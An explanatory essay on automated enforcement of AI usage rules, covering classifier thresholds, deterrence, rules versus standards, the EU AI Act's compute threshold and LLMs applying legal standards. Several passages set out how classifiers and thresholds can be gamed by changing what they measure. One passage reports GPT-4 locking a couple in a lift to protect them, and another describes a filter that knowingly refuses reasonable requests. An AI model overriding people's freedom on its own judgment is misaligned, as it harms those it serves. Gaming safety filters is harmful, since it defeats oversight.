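# Consistent automated enforcement of AI rules and its effects on legitimacy, evasion and deterrence

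## What automated enforcement is and what consistency means in it

Automated enforcement is the use of software to detect breaches of a rule and apply a consequence, with human review only afterwards, if at all. Speed cameras are a familiar example. Online, copyright filters take down videos, and AI companies use software to check what people type into their chatbots and to block requests or close accounts that appear to break their terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to the July 2026 edition of its *System Trust and Reporting*. That is about 63,000 a day, which leaves little time for a person to consider each one. The January edition reported 1.45 million bans for the previous six months.

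Software can apply the same test to everyone, and people can learn in advance what the test is. Both facts may make enforcement easier to accept, but also easier to evade.

### From the written command to the appeal

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, divide the process into surveillance, analysis and action, and use a red-light camera as an example. A sensor triggers when a car enters the junction after the light has turned red, and the camera records the date, the time and the car's speed. Software uses the number plate to find the registered owner, then prints and mails a ticket. Dividing the process into smaller steps shows more clearly where consistency applies and where someone has made a choice.

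Even a plain written rule leaves choices to whoever automates it. In an experiment that Hartzog, Conti and their co-authors presented in 2013, 52 programmers, working without conferring, each wrote a program to enforce a speed limit using the same record of one car's speed over an hour-long commute. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to the Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*, a commentary on the study. The law did not specify whether a minute of unbroken speeding is one offence or sixty, because officers with speed guns had never needed to decide. The programmers also had to choose between punishing every excess and tolerating small ones, as Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports. Afterwards, all but one said they would not drive on roads policed by their own programs, and the exception said she would if she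 could write in a back door for herself. Each program would have treated every driver alike, but its programmer had made the choices that an officer would otherwise have made at the roadside.

AI companies now write out their rules at length before they build the filters that enforce them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company drafts a "constitution" for its biology filter, a collection of rules that separates permitted from restricted content. It then uses data developed from these rules to train a classifier, a program that sorts content into those two classes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a similar filter with its own constitution, says the rules need this detail because a topic such as self-harm or cyber abuse includes both harmful and legitimate uses. The rules therefore have to name what to allow, such as victim support and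 journalism, as well as what to block.

Software cannot observe harm or intent directly, so it measures a proxy, a feature that stands in for what the enforcer cares about. A red-light camera uses a car's position at a moment in time as a proxy for dangerous driving, and the registered owner as a proxy for the driver. A chatbot's filter uses the words of the conversation. Proxies allow gaming, which means changing what the enforcer measures without changing the conduct that the rule is meant to govern. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives an example of a weak proxy in software that grades essays partly by their vocabulary. Good writers tend to use a wider vocabulary, so the grades may track those of human teachers quite well. But a pupil who learns that vocabulary counts can raise the grade of a nonsensical essay by adding long words.

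The classifier computes a score from the proxy, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. The threshold can be lenient, as with red-light cameras, which often have a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Anthropic chose a strict threshold for the cybersecurity filter on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter also blocks requests that the company knows are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", someone who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only harmless material, but the model also refuses reasonable requests.

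Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConformalGuard* that tuning a threshold on a validation set does not guarantee its false-alarm rate after deployment. The language models they tested also produced only 10 or 11 distinct scores, so moving the threshold from one score to the next changes the verdict on many cases at once.

Anthropic runs its classifiers on every request to the Fable models and sends most requests that trigger them to a less capable model, with a notice to the user, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The checks also cover files and search results, so a user can trigger a block with text that somebody else wrote. Heavier measures depend on a record of conduct. For business customers who use the models through its programming interface, Anthropic bases warnings on the level of violations across the whole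 account, as described in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, considers severity and past violations when choosing between a warning, a restriction and a ban, according to OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026).

Human review can come before or after the verdict. When OpenAI's software flags possible violence, staff review the context because automated systems may miss "intent or nuance" (*Our commitment to community safety*), so only the detection is automatic. Elsewhere, a person first reviews the case on appeal. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, a little over one in ten of those appealed. That figure can't be taken as the error rate for all bans, because there was roughly one appeal for every 29 bans and nobody knows how many of the people who didn't appeal had a good case.

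### Which AI rules are meant

The term "AI rules" covers three bodies of rules that bind different parties. Usage policies bind the people who use a system. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), for instance, prohibits fraud, spam, academic dishonesty, and automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing or credit without human review. Most of the enforcement described so far applies rules of this kind.

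Rules of conduct for models apply to the software itself. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a public document containing hard rules that neither users nor developers can override and defaults that they can. One reason for writing so much down, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is that explicit policies reduce "variation across similar prompts" and so make behaviour more predictable. Checking a model against such a document takes the same steps as policing a user. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, split the Model Spec into 225 clauses and wrote 596 test prompts, each with a short note on what would count as compliance. A second model grades every response from 1 to 7, and a 6 or a 7 passes. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87% of the time. The remedy differs, since a developer retrains a model but warns or bans a user.

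Laws on AI developers bind the companies, and officials enforce them. But a company often has to use software to comply, which can go wrong when the software has no good proxy for what the law covers. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. During those weeks Americans and foreigners got the same treatment, although the order required Anthropic to exclude only foreigners.

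### Three meanings of "consistent"

People who praise automated enforcement as consistent may mean any of three things. Uniformity means treating like cases alike, whoever is involved. Predictability is the degree to which people can know in advance how, when and where an authority will enforce a rule. Fixity means always giving the same answer to the same input.

A speed camera at a signposted spot has all three, which is perhaps why the word "consistency" so easily covers them all. A random check does not have all three. Suppose customs officers search one traveller in twenty, chosen by a random number generator. The check is uniform because every traveller faces the same 5% chance. Everyone can know the rate, but no one can foresee who will be picked. The check lacks fixity because the same person with the same suitcase may walk through on Monday and be searched on Tuesday.

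A filter that never changes, but whose workings the operator keeps secret, is uniform and fixed, but outsiders cannot predict it until they have tried enough inputs. With the back door she wanted, the programmer would have had a system that was fixed and, for her, entirely predictable, but not uniform.

AI systems frequently lack fixity, the property that people most often take for granted in software. Guo and Wolfe draw five scores from their grader for each response and take the median, which would be unnecessary if the grader always returned the same number. Companies also retrain their filters. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution behind Fable 5's biology classifier, and in its tests the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. A student's question about a lab result might have set off the filter in July and passed a month later. The update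 reached Anthropic's own apps before other companies' cloud platforms, so the filter also lacked uniformity for a while, because the result could depend on where the student asked.

A rule can have all three properties without being sensible. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes inconsistency, a form of arbitrariness that automation can fix, from the lack of a good reason, which it cannot. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent in all three senses but has no good reason for the choice.

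### When the threat of a penalty deters

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968. In its simplest form, a breach is worth *b* to the person who commits it, and a fine *F* follows with chance *p*. Someone who cares only about the average outcome expects *b* − *pF* from the breach and nothing from compliance. The threat therefore deters when

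*pF* > *b*.

If the gain from breaking a rule (*b*) is 50 and the fine (*F*) is 200, the chance of a fine (*p*) has to exceed one in four to deter people. Automation mainly affects *p*. If *p* were 90%, a fine of 56 would be enough. Deterrence depends on the chance people believe they face, so predictability matters from the start. For example, a camera that nobody knows about doesn't deter anyone until the tickets arrive.

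Gaming lowers *p*, the chance of a fine. If a person can spend *c* to disguise the breach and reduce that chance to *p*′, the threat deters them only if *c* + *p*′*F* is also greater than *b*. With the fine of 200 and the 90% chance, the expected penalty is 180 against a gain of 50. A disguise that costs 10 and cuts the chance to 10% lowers the total expected cost to 30, which is less than the gain. Enforcement is as consistent as before, but it no longer deters anyone who knows the disguise.

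False alarms also weaken deterrence. If the system fines compliant people with probability *q*, complying carries an expected fine of *qF*, and the condition for deterrence becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > *b*. False alarms can also cause over-deterrence, where people give up lawful or useful conduct for fear of a penalty.

A blocked request fits the model less well than a fine does, because the user loses that attempt but may lose little else, and can try again. This is one reason for warnings and bans that build up across an account. Anthropic has added something close to a small fine. It bills users for certain requests that its classifiers stop before the AI model has produced any output, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to biology, distillation (using a model's output to train another model) and the development of frontier language models, the categories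 in which the company's false-positive rates are lowest. Cybersecurity requests stopped at the same point are free. So the company imposes the penalty where it will fall on the fewest innocent people, which is roughly what the formula with *q* implies it should do.

### Why rare breaches produce many false alarms

A false positive is a permitted act that the system flags as a breach. The number of false positives depends on the classifier's accuracy and, more than most people expect, on how rare breaches are. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests break the rule, a classifier that catches 99% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of permitted requests will flag 99 breaches and 9,999 permitted requests.

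| | Requests | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Permitted | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 | 989,902 |

Fewer than one in a hundred alarms is true. A company that banned an account after every alarm would punish about 101 innocent users for each guilty one. The classifier could flag only about one in 10,000 permitted requests if true alarms were to be as common as false ones.

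Current systems come much nearer to that than the example does. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter that its developers ran silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million. The true number of forbidden requests is unknown, but if it were 100 in a million, as in the example, and the filter caught 99 of them, the other 401 refusals would be mistakes, or about four in five. That share of mistakes is tolerable when the consequence is an answer from a weaker model, but much harder to defend when it is the loss of an account.

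Uniform, fixed enforcement also concentrates mistakes on particular people. A fixed classifier repeats its error on the same kind of request, whereas a tired official errs against different people at different times. Anthropic, for example, tells professional biologists that it does not recommend the Fable models for their research.

### Legitimacy against evasion

People obey an authority not only because they fear a penalty but also because they believe it is entitled to be obeyed. Research on procedural justice links this belief, called legitimacy, to how fairly the authority treats them. If *m* is the guilt or loss of self-respect a person would feel from defying an authority they regard as legitimate, they comply when *pF* + *m* > *b*. Predictable, uniform enforcement may raise *m*, because people can see that others face the same test and can plan their own conduct around it. It may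 also lower *p* for anyone who studies the test in order to pass it. Whether such enforcement gains more through legitimacy than it loses through evasion may well depend on the rule. A few people who evade a parking rule do little harm, but even one who evades a rule against helping to build weapons could do a great deal.

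## Precise rules, vague standards and the evasion each invites

A speed limit of 50 km/h and an instruction to "drive reasonably" may aim at the same conduct, but people can evade them in different ways. Legal theorists call the speed limit a rule, because lawmakers settle its content before anyone acts. They call the instruction a standard, because a judge or official decides what it requires after seeing what a particular driver did. Under a rule, people know exactly how far they can go, which helps honest and crafty drivers alike. Under a standard they have to guess, but they may be able to influence the person who decides.

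### Why frequent conduct favours rules

The legal economist Louis Kaplow proposed distinguishing rules from standards by whether their content is set before or after people act. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), he argues that rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to study the conduct in advance. Standards take more work to use, because people have to predict what an adjudicator will decide, and the adjudicator then has to work it out.

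Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply in each case, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 to apply. The standard costs less in total until the 20th case, when both have cost 120. After 1,000 cases, the rule has cost 1,100 and the standard 5,020. A company that closes accounts on Anthropic's scale spreads the cost of drafting over so many decisions that it adds almost nothing to each one.

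A "case" here is any occasion on which someone has to work out what the law requires, whether or not it reaches a court. In a later survey, *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) warns against judging how often cases arise by the number of lawsuits. Thousands of dry cleaners may follow a rule on disposing of solvents without a single dispute. Negligence suits are common, but many concern situations that were unlikely to arise and may never recur.

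Rapid change also favours standards. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a safety device that is too expensive to be worth fitting one year and cheap enough the next. A standard that requires cost-justified precautions covers both years, but a rule about the device needs rewriting. With the figures above, a rule rewritten after every ten cases would have cost 220 after twenty cases, against 120 for the standard.

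Kaplow also separates timing from precision, two things people often confuse. Precision is the number of distinctions the law draws, and either a rule or a standard can draw many or few.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Few distinctions | 50 km/h on every road | "Drive reasonably", where the judge looks only at speed |
| Many distinctions | A table of limits by road, vehicle and weather | "Drive reasonably", where the judge weighs road, vehicle, weather and traffic |

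Kaplow argues that rules can be subtler than standards, contrary to what many writers assume. A judge applying a standard could in principle consider everything, but no judge has the time. Tax codes draw far more distinctions than a jury would if simply asked what a taxpayer ought to pay. Subtlety that people can't foresee also won't affect what they do, however careful the judge is.

Whether a law works as a rule or a standard also depends on more than its wording. If everyone knows that courts will follow a particular government study when they decide which chemicals are "hazardous", the standard works much like a rule. Precedent has a similar effect, as Korobkin shows with a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" flats. Once courts treat any flat without heating as uninhabitable, that part of the standard has become a rule.

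Korobkin adds that a rule which officials enforce "rarely or randomly" has turned into a standard. His example supports a narrower claim, because it concerns courts that review every circumstance of a divorce before deciding whether to apply a custody rule. If police check one car in fifty at random, the speed limit is just as definite, and drivers are unsure only whether police will catch them.

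### What precision gains and loses

Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, further divides precision into transparency, accessibility and congruence. A rule is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone it addresses, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted. He illustrates the conflict between these qualities with airline pilots, who ought to retire when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. A regulator could ground every pilot at 60, ground any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

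Everyone understands the age limit, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. "Unreasonable risk" sounds close to what the regulator wants, but officials can disagree about what is reasonable. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are hard to use. Adding exceptions to the age limit doesn't solve the problem, because the regulator then has to define them. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots is vague, and one based on a test of strength and running speed may have little to do with flying.

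Diver suggests measuring these qualities by giving a sample of people hypothetical cases and asking them to apply the rule. Agreement among them would indicate transparency, agreement with the rule's author would indicate congruence, and the time they took would indicate accessibility. The experiment with 52 programmers came close to such a test, and an ordinary speed limit, the textbook example of a clear rule, did badly in it.

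How precise a rule should be depends on its purpose. Diver finds that lawmakers tend to define offences precisely and leave penalties vague, because everybody has to understand the prohibition, but only a few officials apply the penalty, and in far fewer cases. OpenAI's practice of weighing severity and past violations before it chooses a sanction fits this pattern. A heavy caseload, however, favours more precise penalties. Of four US agencies that Diver had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the most cases and the most transparent standard for setting penalties. Companies that automate sanctions on a large scale can expect the same pressure towards precision.

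### Staying within the letter of a rule

A rule is over-inclusive if it forbids conduct that doesn't cause the harm its author wanted to prevent, and under-inclusive if it permits conduct that does. The age limit for pilots is both, because it grounds some older pilots who are fit to fly and allows some younger ones who aren't. Harmless people burdened by an over-inclusive rule ask for exemptions, and evaders exploit an under-inclusive one by causing the harm in ways it permits.

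One of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's main objections to rules in "Problems with Rules" (1995) is that their clear edges let wrongdoers choose conduct that falls just outside them and does the same harm. Suppose a regulator bans ten chemicals that cause 95% of the poisoning in a river. If factories respond by switching to an eleventh that is just as toxic, most of the poisoning may continue, even though the list was good when the regulator wrote it and every factory is obeying the law.

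Diver expects the opposite, that transparent rules discourage evasion, since violations are easy to prove and there is little point in paying to conceal or dispute them. The two claims are compatible, because Diver is thinking of people who break a rule and try to get away with it, while Sunstein is thinking of people who evade a rule without breaking it. Which kind of evasion matters more depends on how easily people can change what the rule measures. Pilots can't change their age, so Sunstein's objection barely applies to an age limit, however poorly age predicts accidents. It applies much more to a rule about solvents, because a factory can change its solvent in a week. Likewise, a classifier is easier to game if it relies on features that people can readily change.

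Tax law has the solvent problem on a large scale, and Kaplow concedes that settling its details in advance may be unwise because people use them to plan their way around the law. He adds that a simple tax rule may invite elaborate avoidance schemes, and that a more complicated rule that defeats them could save money overall, even after counting what everyone spends to learn it. Another remedy is to draw the line well inside the harmless area, as Anthropic did with the safety margin on its cybersecurity filter. The rule then lets through fewer harmful acts but blocks more harmless ones.

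Sunstein also warns that rules can drive discretion underground. Officials who find a rule's result intolerable may avoid applying it and not say why. A prosecutor who thinks a mandatory sentence too harsh can charge a lesser offence, and a jury can acquit. The law stays uniform on paper, but prosecutors and juries make the real decision without having to justify it. Automation removes some of this hidden discretion, since with a traffic camera there is no officer to take pity on the driver, but it creates other kinds. Whoever sets the threshold or keeps the list of exempt accounts also has discretion, and may use it where the people affected can't see.

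### How a large firm can exploit a standard

Vague standards invite evasion too, because they give people a reason to manipulate the decision itself. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator who decides whether banks must hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Extra capital makes the whole banking system safer. Each bank knows what it would cost to comply, but the regulator doesn't and has to set one requirement for all. The regulator can use a rule, which sets the requirement at the outset, or a standard, which means telling banks to take due care, watching what they do and then setting the requirement. Under a standard, any bank that guessed the requirement wrong pays extra to adjust.

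Watching banks is useful to a regulator when there are many small ones. In one of the paper's examples, with the figures multiplied by 100, extra capital at one bank is worth 50 to society and costs the bank either 10 or 100. The regulator has no idea what share of banks have low costs. It expects an average cost of 55, more than the benefit of 50, so the best rule requires no extra capital and society gains nothing. Under a standard, the low-cost banks raise their capital immediately, partly because each takes its own low costs as a sign that others have them too. The regulator requires extra capital of everyone only if more than 55% of banks have already raised it. Society gains an average of 7.6 per bank, even though a late change costs a bank 5.

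A single large bank can defeat a standard by waiting until compliance is no longer worth requiring. Suppose extra capital brings a benefit of 75, the bank's cost is equally likely to be 10 or 100, and a late change costs another 70. A rule that requires the capital from the start gains 75 − 55 = 20 on average. Under a standard, the bank does nothing even if its cost is low, because it knows a sensible regulator won't force it to comply later. By then, compliance would cost 10 + 70 = 80 for a benefit of 75, so the regulator doesn't act and society gains nothing.

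The result depends heavily on the cost of changing late. If that cost were 20 instead of 70, the standard would do slightly better than the rule, with an average gain of 22.5. The bank would start with high capital in either case and reduce it afterwards only if its costs were high.

Kotowski and his co-authors conclude that rules, unlike standards, are immune to strategic posturing. That is true of posturing meant to influence a requirement after the fact, but they assume that regulators enforce rules perfectly, which leaves out the evasion that worried Sunstein. They also assume that the regulator can't fine a bank for its first choice. If it could, waiting would be riskier and the large bank's tactic would be much less appealing.

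### How vague standards deter too much or too little

Even people who don't want to exploit a vague standard may respond to it badly. Later writers usually cite *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) for this result, and an earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), sets out the reasoning. In the simple account of deterrence, the chance *p* of a penalty is the same for everyone who breaks the rule. Under a vague standard, *p* falls as a person takes more care, because a court is more likely to find that care sufficient.

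In one example, a firm chooses between no precautions, moderate ones and heavy ones. If a court later finds its precautions inadequate, the firm pays for all the harm it was expected to cause.

| Precautions | Cost | Expected harm | Cost plus harm | Chance of liability, court A | Firm's expected cost, court A | Chance of liability, court B | Firm's expected cost, court B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
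| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90% | 90 | 30% | 30 |
| Moderate | 20 | 50 | 70 | 50% | 45 | 25% | 32.5 |
| Heavy | 35 | 40 | 75 | 10% | 39 | 20% | 43 |

Moderate precautions are best for society, at a total cost of 70. A clear rule requiring them would work, since the firm would pay 20 to comply and owe nothing more. Under court A, the firm takes heavy precautions, spending an extra 15 to prevent harm worth 10, because this also cuts its chance of liability from 50% to 10%. Under court B, which seldom finds anyone liable and hardly distinguishes careful firms from careless ones, the firm takes no precautions.

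Calfee and Craswell express the balance between these forces in one formula. Let *x* be the amount of risk a firm takes, *L*(*x*) the expected harm, and *F*(*x*) the chance that a court finds the firm liable. At the socially best level, *x*\*, the firm's gain from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − *F*(*x*\*)] *L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*) *L*(*x*\*).

The first term is the extra harm the firm expects not to pay for. The second is the extra chance of having to pay for all the harm. If the second term is larger, the firm is too cautious. Over-deterrence is most likely when a small change in conduct greatly alters the chance of liability and a slight breach leads to a large bill.

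The usual remedy for imperfect detection is to multiply the penalty by one over the chance of punishment, so a firm that faces a 50% chance would pay double. This can strengthen the push towards excessive care. With court A, doubling would raise the expected cost of moderate precautions to 70 but that of heavy ones to only 43. A better remedy in this case is to charge only for the harm beyond what a compliant firm would have caused. The expected damages for moderate precautions then fall to 9 at most, so a firm has no reason to spend another 15 to avoid them. Calfee and Craswell show that, in the general model, firms that pay only this increment never take too much care, though they may take too little.

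An account ban works like full damages, because a user who slightly breaks a vague rule loses as much as one who seriously breaks it. Refusing a single request is closer to the incremental charge. So a vague usage policy is likely to deter more legitimate work if it is enforced with bans than with refusals.

Diver reports that many regulators think vague rules deter better than precise ones when penalties are modest. The formula allows for that only under particular conditions, and *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, finds that reducing uncertainty tends to lead people to take more compliant positions. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, describe large corporations that lobby for clearer rules and will accept less favourable ones in exchange. CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary of their work (2017) connects the harm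 from uncertainty to targeted enforcement, where a bigger departure from the law is more likely to attract the regulator. Uncertainty then hurts a firm that falls short of the law more than it helps a firm that has done more than enough.

### When a command is too vague to enforce

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, American courts strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they like. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people loitering or wandering the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification when the police asked. Police had stopped or arrested Edward Lawson under it about fifteen times in less than two years. The Court held that the law was too vague because it left each officer to decide what counted as credible.

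Diver treats the doctrine as a defence of transparency, and cites a similar complaint about a university that punished students for "misconduct" without defining it. He adds that a law can also fail to give fair warning by being too detailed for anyone to navigate. The doctrine still allows many standards, such as "reasonable care", which courts apply in accident cases every day. It also doesn't bind private companies, so an AI company can close an account under terms too vague for a criminal statute.

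### The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act

Precise rules and vague standards both have weaknesses, so lawmakers often switch between them or combine them. Johnston (1991) predicts in *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process* that courts will alternate endlessly between rules and open-ended balancing. Kotowski and his co-authors suggest a hybrid in which a rule first narrows the choices and a standard later settles what remains.

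The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a different hybrid for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and reduce the serious risks they discover. They must report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. The original timetable allowed the European Commission to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from 2 August 2026.

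A developer can work out before training which side of the 10<sup>25</sup>-operation line a model will fall on. A common estimate of the operations needed multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is under the line. With 115 billion parameters, it would take just over 10<sup>25</sup>.

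But computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. A developer near the threshold could train a smaller model and make up the difference with better data, a more efficient training method, or more computation when the model answers questions, which doesn't count as training. As methods improve, equally capable models need less computation, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover each year, even if nobody tries to evade it. The Act's recitals do count the computation spent on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic training data, so splitting the work into stages doesn't reduce the total.

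The Act backs up the threshold with a standard, which lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. A developer that uses less computation to build an equally capable model therefore can't count on avoiding designation. The Act also addresses over-inclusiveness by letting a developer above the threshold argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risks. The Commission can also amend the threshold as technology changes.

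How much the power to designate deters evasion will depend on whether developers expect the Commission to use it. Each designation requires a separate investigation, and this case-by-case work makes standards expensive to enforce. The Commission also has no numerical trigger to alert it to models below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. If designations are rare, developers will probably treat that threshold as the only test.

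A developer can use the large bank's tactic here too. Once designated, it takes on the extra duties but isn't held responsible for all the risk it created earlier, so it has less reason than the firm facing court A to be over-cautious. It also has less to lose by waiting. Once a model is in wide use, its developer can argue that new precautions would be disruptive and expensive. If the developer has already published the model's parameters, designating it doesn't remove the copies others have downloaded.

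## Can software apply a standard consistently?

Standards are expensive to apply because someone has to interpret them in every case. If software could do that work for almost nothing, lawmakers might no longer have to choose between a precise rule and a flexible standard. Casey and Niblett (2017) predict this outcome in *The Death of Rules and Standards*. Legislators would set a broad goal, and machines would translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands" for every possible situation. The software would then send each person the command, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive, that fits the decision they face.

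Suppose the goal is to keep traffic moving without too many injuries. Software could combine the weather, the traffic and the driver's record, and show "43 km/h" on the dashboard. The driver would get an instruction as clear as a speed limit and as sensitive to circumstances as "drive reasonably". This would also meet Kaplow's objection that subtlety is wasted if people can't foresee what it requires of them, because the driver only has to read a number.

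Software that predicts outcomes can make a goal easier to apply, but lawmakers still have to agree on the goal. A program designed only to prevent accidents would set every speed limit at zero, so lawmakers would have to decide how much delay to accept to prevent an injury. With a standard, they can leave that decision to judges, which sometimes allows lawmakers who disagree to pass a law.

Endicott and Yeung (2021) object in *The Death of Law?* that a society run by micro-directives would have replaced law with management. They concede that general rules are partly arbitrary, since lawmakers could often have drawn the line somewhere else. But people can use general rules to order their own lives, and officials who apply a rule can point to it as their reason. Officials can give no such reason for a personalised command that a machine derives from patterns in data. Endicott and Yeung would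 allow personalised commands for some purposes, but not as the ordinary way to govern.

Both sides assume that software can apply a standard consistently, and researchers have now tested whether it can.

### A car accident put to judges and to GPT-5

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that legal scholars Klerman and Spamann had earlier put to 61 US federal judges. In the case, a woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law, as the case materials describe it, caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The accident happens in one state and both friends live in the other, so the judge must decide which state's law applies.

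Some judges imagined sitting in Wyoming, where a plain rule tells courts to use the law of the place of the accident. Others imagined sitting in South Dakota, where courts use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this standard to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which friend seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times.

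| Decisions that followed the law | Wyoming rule | South Dakota standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 10 of 13 (77%) | 22 of 48 (46%) | 32 of 61 (52%) |
| GPT-5 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 200 of 200 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The judges did better under the rule, but too few of them sat in Wyoming for the difference to be statistically significant. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, and the other models Posner and Saran tested followed the law in 50% to 92% of cases. GPT-4.1, an older model, scored 50% because it chose the law of the friends' home state every time, which was right in South Dakota and wrong in Wyoming.

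It is also doubtful that GPT-5 was applying a standard. Under South Dakota's test, courts consider several factors, including where the injury occurred, and Posner and Saran are not sure that a judge who gave more weight to the place of the accident made a mistake. One judge chose Kansas because the car came from there and both the accident and the woman's treatment took place there. Klerman and Spamann had themselves remarked that the shared home state had arguably "morphed into a rule" in South Dakota's courts. GPT-5 may have scored 100% under the standard by applying that rule.

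### Following the law and judging well

The judges tended to depart from the law by avoiding the cap. The law called for it in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in only 31%. Posner and Saran suggest that some of them thought it unjust to cut a badly injured woman's compensation by two-thirds, although the sample is too small to establish this. The older model GPT-4o also avoided the cap, but only under the standard. It wrongly chose Nebraska law 21 times, and in seven of those decisions it mentioned that Nebraska had no cap. GPT-5 never did this. Whether that makes it a better judge depends on whether judges should soften laws with harsh results.

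In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference between following a statute and judging a case. For each of 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, lawyers wrote out three judgments: the court's own, one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one that relied on unsupported grounds. The researchers tested models on 128 of the cases and recorded which judgment each model's outcome most resembled. GPT-5.6 came closest to the court in 120 cases and to the rigid application of the statute in seven of the other eight. Eight misses is a small sample, but the other three commercial models also tended to err towards rigidity. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model with downloadable weights, missed 58 cases, mostly by coming closest to the judgment that relied on unsupported grounds. These figures treat the court's decision as correct, so they measure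 how closely the models match courts, whether or not the courts judged well.

Uniform judgement can also mean applying one group's view to everybody. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and about 250 people for the "reasonable" amount in 25 legal situations, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's but varied less, and sometimes a model treated a variable standard as a fixed rule. The models' answers tended to be more favourable to governments and companies, and closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. The models had to answer without reasoning, so they might do better with a full case and time to work through it. Still, relying on a single model would mean applying the same idea of what is reasonable in every trial, instead of combining the views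 of twelve jurors.

### When models read the same principle differently

The principles that AI companies write for their models can be much vaguer than South Dakota's test. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an exchange in which GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After hearing that a deadly virus was spreading outside, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe.

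To see how often models disagree about such principles, the researchers turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude into rules. Five models from other developers then judged whether the replies in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85% of them.

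He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the judges finds that a reply complies, the score is

*D* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

A unanimous panel scores 0, an even split scores 1, and a vote of four to one scores about 0.72.

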